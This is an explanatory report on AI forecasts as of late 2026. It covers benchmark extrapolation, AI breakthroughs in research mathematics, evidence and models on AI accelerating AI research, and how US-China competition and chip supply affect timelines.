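The first method reaches 50% after 24 years and the second after five and a half.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, is a real example. The best systems scored under 2% when the benchmark came out in 2024, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Todd reports that the top score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. With 2% in November 2024 as the starting point, a straight line through the first two scores gives 66% for September 2026, and a straight line in log-odds gives 88%. Both are too low, but the log-odds forecast is much closer.

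People made the same mistake before FrontierMath with MATH, a test of competition problems. In 2021, when the best model scored about 7%, the test's creators wrote that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size and that substantial progress would need better algorithms. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence reports that the best score was 50% by June 2022, whereas forecasters had expected about 13%.

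Using log-odds does not fix bad data. On a test with 200 questions, a rise from 2% to 4% means going from four correct answers to eight, and luck could account for much of that. Forecasts are most valuable at this early stage, when the scores are also least informative. The trend can also bend later, for example if the last few questions are far harder than the rest or contain errors.

### Mathematics in 2026

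The most dramatic forecasting failure so far concerns research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem as important as a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd, who himself gave AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that it would happen soon, the AI critic Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy".

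| Date | AI in mathematics |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Still struggles with high-school problems |
| July 2025 | Wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| October 2025 | Begins to help solve minor open problems |
| May 2026 | Disproves the unit distance conjecture |
| September 2026 | OpenAI announces an AI solution, still to be confirmed, to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem |
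| October 2026 | OpenAI releases AI results on 372 open problems |
| November 2026 | Proves the Riemann hypothesis, with a mathematician at Anthropic |

The unit distance conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a mathematician wrote that he would have recommended an AI's paper disproving the conjecture to a leading journal without hesitation, and that no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard. He bet that progress would not plateau soon.

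Proofs are an extreme case of all-or-nothing scoring, because one unrepaired gap can make a proof worthless. If a proof takes a hundred independent steps, a system that gets 95% of steps right completes it 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, since real systems can check their work and try again, but they show how a modest gain in reliability could take a system from completing almost no proofs to completing many.

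The change looked even more sudden because each attempt took little compute. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems for the October release and published results on 372 of them, or 9%. About 63% of these were full solutions, and most of the others solved special cases. Each took the equivalent of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use on average. A success rate of 0.1% would have produced about four results from the same list, and few people would have noticed.

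The results surprised specialists. The mathematician Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had considered one of them, a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction". His colleague Roman Sauer was stunned to find one of his own techniques in the solutions to two unrelated problems.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 fell in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. A forecaster who relied on the historical rate, which was less than one a year, would have expected none or perhaps one.

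Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. So the AI results were not mainly counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by searching through many cases.

Progress looks less dramatic on a smaller list of open problems, which Epoch AI maintains and ranks by importance with the help of mathematicians (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that AI had solved ten of the 49 problems by autumn 2026, half of them with human help. The ten included six of the 22 least important problems and one of the three most important. These numbers are small, but they don't suggest that AI could solve only minor problems.

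### What the evidence showed in 2025

The survey respondents answered before most of the relevant evidence existed, and much more was available a year later. The *International AI Safety Report* states that GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored about 25% on FrontierMath. That is less than halfway from 2% to 50% in percentage points, but almost three-quarters of the way in log-odds. Models had also won gold at the olympiad in July 2025.

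In October, mathematicians began to use AI on the problems left by Paul Erdős, which range from curiosities to central questions. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes the early successes as minor. They were also hard to interpret. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 Erdős problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but some of the solutions were years old and had gone unnoticed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announcement of its open-problems list raised a similar doubt about the AI results, because it was unclear how hard people had tried to solve these problems before.

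The main reason for caution was that FrontierMath and the olympiad use problems with known answers. Todd thought there might be a large gap between solving such problems and having a new idea. In an interview with Epoch AI, the mathematician Daniel Litt thought olympiad gold was a good baseline for what models could do and that their abilities might stay uneven for a long time.

These doubts were reasonable, but they did not justify much confidence that the gap would take decades to close. By the end of 2025, the evidence strongly suggested that AI would soon master very hard problems with known answers. It could not show when AI would solve famous open problems, because AI had solved almost none and there was no trend to extrapolate. A forecaster could have defended a probability well above 7% that this would happen by the end of 2027, but could hardly have defended a confident prediction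 that it would happen in 2026.

The right signs are also easier to pick out afterwards. Someone who had generalised from mathematics to all research would have expected too much elsewhere. In November 2026, for example, models designed AI tests for METR's staff, who found none of the tests useful.

Progress was still hard to measure when the breakthroughs began. In August 2026, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) described faster discovery in mathematics as likely but hard to benchmark. Two months later, *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), written by a mathematician, reported that several of his colleagues expected AI companies to lose interest in mathematics soon, and called this wishful thinking. It described First Proof, in which mathematicians submit unpublished results from their current work, as probably the most comprehensive test of research ability. However,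 First Proof has not run long enough for anyone to extrapolate from it.

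## AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies now use AI to write code, run experiments and analyse results, so better AI helps them develop still better AI. If this feedback loop is strong enough, progress keeps getting faster, a possibility known as an intelligence explosion. If it is weak, AI speeds up research, but the speedup eventually levels off.

Experts disagree about how much AI will speed up AI research. Toner, Beers and colleagues describe the disagreement in *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Some observers expect rapid acceleration, while others regard AI as one more software tool for researchers.

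### What makes the loop accelerate or fade

The outcome depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to research and how much harder it makes the next improvement to find. Ideas get harder to find because researchers tend to use up the easy ones first.

In a hypothetical example, AI software takes 12 months to double in efficiency. That doubling lets researchers get more done each month, but the next doubling takes more work. The table shows what happens if both effects repeat with every doubling.

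| Research done per month grows by | Work needed for the next doubling grows by | Time for the second doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.5× | 9 months | 3.8 years |
| 2× | 2× | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.5× | 2× | 16 months | 50 years |

In the top row, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. If this pattern continued, doublings would become infinitely fast at the end of the fourth year, so some other limit, such as the time it takes to train a model, would have to slow progress before then. In the bottom row, progress keeps slowing but never stops. Fairly small differences in the inputs determine whether ten doublings take four years or fifty.

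*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three stages. More capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The second stage can fail even if the others work well, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If a company has ten times the labour but the same number of chips, the main result may be more experiments waiting to be run.

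### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model simulates this loop. It forecasts a series of milestones:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human team working without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

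After AI automates coding, it still has to acquire "research taste", the ability to choose experiments worth running. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, comes after the last milestone.

The model measures progress in effective compute, so the forecasters must estimate how much an Automated Coder needs. They have tried three methods.

The original forecasting method uses METR's time horizon. In April 2026, Kokotajlo assumed that an Automated Coder would have to complete tasks that take a person a year, with an 80% success rate. The longest 80% horizon that month was 1.5 hours, and a working year is about 2,000 hours, so the horizon had to double ten or eleven times. At his estimate of four months per doubling, that would take until late 2029. His median forecast for an Automated Coder was mid-2028, which makes sense only if the doublings get faster. Lifland and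 colleagues acknowledge that people disagree strongly about how much faster, and that the answer can change the forecast enormously.

The time horizon also varies with the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, the horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks that can be checked easily and with few resources, and two or three times shorter on typical internal tasks at AI companies. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 20-fold gap equals about 17 months of progress.

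In August the group added a method it prefers, based on the coding speed-up, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the group assumes that the speed-up minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder. The speed-up minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028 for the Automated Coder.

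Changing one of his estimates at a time gives quite different dates:

| Assumption changed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Speed-up today is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Speed-up today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| An Automated Coder needs a speed-up of 32 | September 2028 |

The present speed-up from AI is hard to measure. A METR experiment with software developers gave speed-up factors between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought these were too low, because many developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Anthropic's employees reported an average factor of 4 in April, but people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a judgement between these figures.

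The third method uses revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder.

Total revenue can be misleading about the pace of progress, however. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total's growth rate rises as Anthropic's share does, even if neither company's growth rate changes.

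### From parameters to a range of years

The forecasters give a range of values for each input. The model draws one value from each range, simulates the future, and repeats this many times with new draws. If an Automated Coder arrives by a given date in 70% of the simulations, the forecast is a 70% chance that it arrives by that date.

The forecasters then adjust the results for what the model may have missed. For example, co-author Brendan Halstead's inputs produced a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these figures were overconfident and lowered them to 60% and 80%.

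The resulting ranges can be very wide. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 10th percentile for superintelligence was 2027 and his 90th was 2195. Lifland's were 2028 and 2165. These ranges allow both for a loop that accelerates within a few years and for one that fades, as in the invented example above. They are too wide to give a useful date, but they conflict with the view that superintelligence before 2030 is practically impossible, since both men gave it at least a 10% chance.

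Lifland and colleagues list other weaknesses. The model assumes that training data improves in step with algorithms, but data could slow progress more than this assumption implies. It leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip design and manufacturing, which would make later progress faster. Until August it also left out the time needed to retrain models with new methods. This omission made very rapid progress look too likely, and the group suspects it has overlooked similar delays.

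They also admit they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the simple speed-up model's results before he set his inputs for it.

### Forecasts from January to August 2026

The medians for an Automated Coder moved earlier with each update:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
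|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change came mostly from the time horizon. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that METR had revised its measurements and that new models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

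Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. He did so because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him, not because of a measured trend. If the horizon doubles every four months, this change brings the milestone forward by about six months.

In August, Kokotajlo found that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. He had guessed the inputs before calculating the results, so he had not adjusted them to make the results agree. But he chose all the inputs himself, so his general sense of how close AI was could have influenced each of them. Lifland's range was far wider, with a 90th percentile of October 2070 compared with Kokotajlo's April 2030.

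Another check was the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025, then discarded that draft and wrote another. They drew on trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, and has one ending in which development slows and another in which the race continues.

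A detailed story is very likely to be wrong somewhere. If it contains 20 independent claims, each 90% likely, the chance that all of them come true is 12%. Astral Codex Ten suggested reading the scenario as a future at about the 80th percentile for speed. The scenario is more useful as a schedule, because its authors can compare it with events and adjust their forecasts. In August they judged that progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

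### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November, METR published the most direct evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up AI research. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free during the work.

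METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate plausible.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave speedups of 1.1 to 2.9 times.

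Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because the scores of Anthropic's older models were too low in the company's own data, or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its competitors do.

METR also guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

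Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI and its analysis of several possible bottlenecks. The full evidence may make a stronger case than the public version, but METR says much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

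METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### How a doubling becomes a 1.7-fold speed-up

From METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Separate causes of faster growth multiply, so one way to divide the doubling is to split the exponent:

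2 = 2^0.8 × 2^0.2 ≈ 1.74 × 1.15

AI accounts for the 1.74 and everything else for the 1.15. Dividing the increase in simple proportion would give 1.8 instead, so the method matters little. The uncertainty in METR's figures matters much more:

| Overall pace compared with before | AI-driven speed-up if AI's share is 50% | If AI's share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.14× | 1.23× |
| 1.4× | 1.18× | 1.31× |
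| 2× | 1.41× | 1.74× |
| 3× | 1.73× | 2.41× |

The low end would have surprised few specialists. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.)

A 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress requires a much larger increase in what researchers get done, because effective compute comes from training compute as well as better algorithms. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.

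Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two are equally important, so research output is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of compute. If compute keeps growing as before, doubling output takes 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labour. She estimates that the speedup currently requires very roughly 10 times the labour.

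This means each researcher would have to do ten days' work every day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because large teams are harder to coordinate. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's estimate. But both numbers could be too high, since Cotra's depends on METR's estimate and a very simple formula, and the staff assessed themselves. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in METR's assessment.

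### Why the forecast moved to 2027

Less than three months before the November update, the AI Futures Model had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 or more by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group. Either something unlikely had happened, the model or its inputs were wrong, or METR's estimate was too high.

The group mostly concluded that its forecasts had been too slow. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. All the forecasters now expected one in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slowed development. They reached this view by comparing several methods:

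| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that employees report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | median of February 2027 |

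Three of the first four methods point to 2027, even though none of the four includes further acceleration from the loop. This strongly supports the revision, because it means that if Anthropic just keeps up its recent pace, the milestone is much closer than the group thought in August.

However, the methods share much of their evidence. Most rely on Anthropic's data, its employees' estimates or METR's assessment, so an error in one source could affect several dates. They all have to assume what level of ability a Superhuman AI Researcher needs. METR also measured progress only on well-specified tasks, while research includes deciding which questions to ask, which is much harder to test.

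The February 2027 date deserves the least weight. It comes from the few model simulations that matched METR's estimate, and these combine inputs in ways the forecasters had considered unlikely. In a typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. P-Zero Research found, in preliminary results, that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. But the AI models failed to design useful AI tests for METR, which suggests that AI still chooses projects poorly when the answer can't be checked automatically.

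Adding a second condition, an AI-driven speed-up of only 1.2x in May 2026, gave later dates. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, and did not reach a firm conclusion about why their earlier forecasts had been wrong.

The forecasters may also have trusted METR's estimate too much. Suppose there was a 4% chance, before METR's report, that the speed-up was at least 1.7. Suppose also that METR had an 80% chance of reporting a figure like this if the speed-up was that large, and a 15% chance if it was smaller. By Bayes' rule, the report would raise the 4% to only 18%. These error rates are invented, and 4% is probably too low a starting figure, because the forecasters had always allowed for mistakes in their model. Starting from 15% would give about 48%. The forecasters were right to change their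 forecast a lot, but a reader with more doubts about METR's estimate could reasonably change theirs less.

### Doubts about the acceleration

Some critics think the acceleration came mainly from something other than AI speeding up AI research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor a year later.

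OpenAI and Anthropic each seem to have sped up once. If AI assistance had doubled the pace again after reasoning models had already doubled it, some company should be moving four times as fast as before. Anthropic may simply have been late to train reasoning models on a large scale. This would also help explain why METR found a smaller acceleration when it included other developers, since OpenAI had sped up during the earlier period METR used for comparison.

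A one-off change in training methods is a serious alternative explanation for the current acceleration, because it could double the pace of progress without setting off a feedback loop. METR saw internal evidence that might rule this out, but Anthropic redacted its reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration, so readers have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement.

The shape of the acceleration is also uncertain. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's scores and found that the data fitted quite well with a sudden jump when the more powerful Mythos models appeared, followed by growth about 1.6 times as fast as before. With so few models and such wide error bars, the apparent change might even be noise. Two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring as a major factor.

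Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could conclude there had been a single jump and no lasting change. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Those scores also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

### Bottlenecks

Even if AI caused the acceleration, the faster pace may not continue. Davidson thinks METR's findings count against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in computing power. They do not test his more moderate view, that a shortage of computing power for experiments might cap progress at several times today's pace.

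He also thinks many new methods may work only in larger training runs. The Transformer's advantage over older designs, for instance, seems to have grown with scale. If this is common, a company with brilliant AI researchers would find fewer improvements with a fixed number of chips than with more.

Tasks that AI does not speed up can be another bottleneck. Thomas Kwa of METR considers the case where more coding cannot make up for less of the other work. If researchers spend half their time on coding, making it ten times as fast speeds up the whole job by a factor of 1.8, and even instant coding would only double the speed. Kwa nevertheless thinks Anthropic's researchers plausibly get more than twice as much done with AI, which would imply that AI helps with more than coding or that they have shifted their time to work where it helps most.

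Cost could also become a limit. According to dprkay, AI use by OpenAI's heaviest-using researchers doubled in about five weeks in summer 2026, to about $7,500 a day each at customer prices. Even if OpenAI's true cost is a tenth of that, use could double only a few more times before it became unaffordable. Companies could prolong this growth by using AI more efficiently, but perhaps only by a few months.

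These limits explain why some people who accept METR's findings still expect slower progress than the AI Futures Project does. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that others are overreacting. But he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless someone slows development.

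Davidson says that whether an intelligence explosion happens "could still go either way". He expects that fully automating AI research would make progress much faster than it is now, even without an explosion.

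## Military and national competition

The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI development. Many people doubt that anyone will, because the United States and China both see AI as a source of military and economic power and fear falling behind. Their rivalry affects forecasts in several ways, not all of which make the predicted dates earlier.

| Effect of rivalry | Effect on timelines |
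|---|---|
| Governments and companies spend more on AI | Shorter |
| Leaders become less willing to slow development | Shorter |
| Each side keeps its methods secret | Probably longer, because ideas spread more slowly |
| One side restricts the other's access to chips | Longer for the side that loses access |
| A war over Taiwan interrupts chip production | Longer |

Secrecy also makes forecasts less certain. Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence for commercial reasons, and governments have stronger reasons to hide military projects. A secret project could be well ahead of public estimates, and forecasters might learn of it only years later.

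### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how competition can push developers into risks that none of them wants. The model gives the probability of a disaster but does not predict when one would happen.

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so choosing a higher safety level makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

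Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success just as bad as a disaster. The number *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, so if *µ* is small, cutting corners can easily decide the race.

Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, know nothing about anyone's capability, and both choose a safety level of 50%. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 51%. Each win is worth 0.5 to it, because its AI is safe half the time, so it gains 0.005. But it also takes one extra point of risk in the half of races it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to change. This is a Nash equilibrium with a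 50% chance of disaster.

With *n* teams, the equilibrium safety level is *µ* / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and his co-authors derive other formulas for teams that know more about one another. With *µ* = 1, the formulas give these chances of a disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
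| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them raise the risk and, more surprisingly, so does knowing more about the teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has to gamble on safety to have a chance of winning, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*, so a team that is far ahead can be more careful.

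Extra teams occasionally make the race safer. If skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes it less likely that the winner is a weak team that took large risks. At *µ* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%.

In this very simple model, all teams have the same enmity, the winner takes everything, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Every team knows exactly how dangerous cutting corners is, so the model leaves out teams that wrongly believe their AI is safe. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the model also has no regulator. Another objection there was that developers need some safety just to make a working product, in which case caution slows them down less than the model assumes.

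The percentages are therefore not estimates of the real risk. The model is more useful for showing which changes would reduce risk, such as building trust between rivals or merging their projects. Even its result about knowledge is hard to apply, because secrecy, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, makes it harder for rivals to trust each other and reach agreements.

### How close the race is

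Outsiders can measure the United States' and China's chips better than most other parts of the AI race. In November 2026, Cottier and Bye estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The two Epoch AI writers identified the cooling equipment in satellite images and estimated how much heat it could remove, which indicates how much power the computers inside can use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were there. They estimated that the site's computing capacity was equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. If the figure for Colossus 2 is exact, that interval is 3% to 12% of its capacity.

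The gap between the Chinese site and the world's largest is also about two years. According to Epoch AI, the largest site in August 2024 had the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s, and the record capacity has doubled every seven months since. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Chinese site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028. The world's largest site had passed that level by February 2025, so the gap would grow to about three years.

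Comparing single sites makes China look further behind than it is, because Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that cites the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. One million H100s is about twelve times the capacity of the Horinger site and nearly that of Colossus 2. However, the United States could try to cut off access to the rented chips.

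China's own production of computing power is much smaller than America's. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Huawei to produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia and thought it unlikely to catch up by 2030, because export controls restrict what it can make. Those controls are a political choice, and CFR calculates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. China has an advantage in electricity, and Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe how its rapid construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap.

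A country can lead in chips without leading in AI. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. China would still have fewer chips to run the model on, but it would not have to repeat the research.

In the race model, a large American lead would leave room for caution. But American companies are also racing one another, and a company years ahead of China may be only months ahead of its nearest American rival.

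### A war over Taiwan

Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's, so a war or blockade there could interrupt the growth in computing power that most forecasts rely on. The computing power of newly sold chips grows about 2.5-fold a year, so about 60% of the total in use comes from the previous twelve months' sales. If production stopped completely, after one year the world would have 40% of the computing power it would otherwise have, and after two years 16%. This is an extreme case, since other countries make some advanced chips and researchers would keep improving algorithms.

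The risk of such a war matters more for distant forecasts than for near ones. If the chance were 3% a year, an invented figure, the chance that a war had occurred would be 3% by the end of 2027 and 35% by the end of 2040.

The Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026) reports that strategists are increasingly worried about Taiwan. In its survey, 40% of the 447 respondents, who came from 72 countries, expected another world war within ten years. This figure is not a probability of war, and it is not specifically about Taiwan.

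War could also speed up AI development by increasing military demand. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, expects an open conflict between the United States and China to have this effect. In a war over Taiwan, though, the shortage of chips would probably outweigh the extra demand within a year or two, because even unlimited spending could not quickly replace Taiwan's chip factories.

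### What foreign policy experts expect

*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports the results of a CFR survey published in July 2026. The survey collected 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June, mostly from people in foreign policy, security, business and research. CFR recruited them from its own members and a network of foreign policy institutes. Of those who gave personal details, 84% were based in North America and 41% were 65 or older, so the results mainly reflect the views of an older American group.

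CFR's questionnaire *AI and the Next Global Order* asked respondents how widely the ability to build the most advanced AI would be spread by 2035, on a slider from 0 (two or three actors) to 100 (dozens). About 46% expected it to stay concentrated and 54% expected it to spread. Only 10% chose a score between 40 and 60, so the average would reflect few respondents' views.

CFR suggests that the two groups disagree about how AI technology will develop. If more computing power keeps producing better AI, only a few companies or countries will be able to afford the best systems. If new methods or chips make advanced AI cheap, many more could build it. The respondents may also have understood the question differently. It asked about the best AI of 2035, which will be much harder to build than today's. Anyone who had today's level in mind would expect AI of that level to spread further.

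Age made a large difference:

| Age | Share expecting concentration |
|---|---|
| 35–49 | 61% |
| 50–64 | 53% |
| 65 and older | 32% |

Giving the three groups equal weight would raise the overall share from 46% to about 49%, which still leaves the experts almost evenly split. In the race model, their disagreement is about the number of teams. Two or three competitors could plausibly negotiate limits, but dozens would find it much harder.

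The experts agreed more about governance. Over 80% expected the rules on AI to be fragmented in 2035, and 53% thought a conflict between the United States and China would fragment them further. More than 70% thought a serious AI accident would make the rules more coherent. The largest group thought a binding international framework, if one emerged, would most likely come from a deal between the United States and China, though this does not mean they expected such a deal.

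### Whether governments could agree to slow down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also scaled back development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Companies can therefore sometimes slow down despite competition. But Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, which would make it hard for American companies to sustain a long slowdown alone. President Trump played down the need to slow development that month, saying "Whoever wins with AI wins."

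People who think governments can agree on limits point out that neither the United States nor China would survive the worst outcomes. At the September summit in Washington, President Xi said AI should always remain under human control. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. They also agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

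Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

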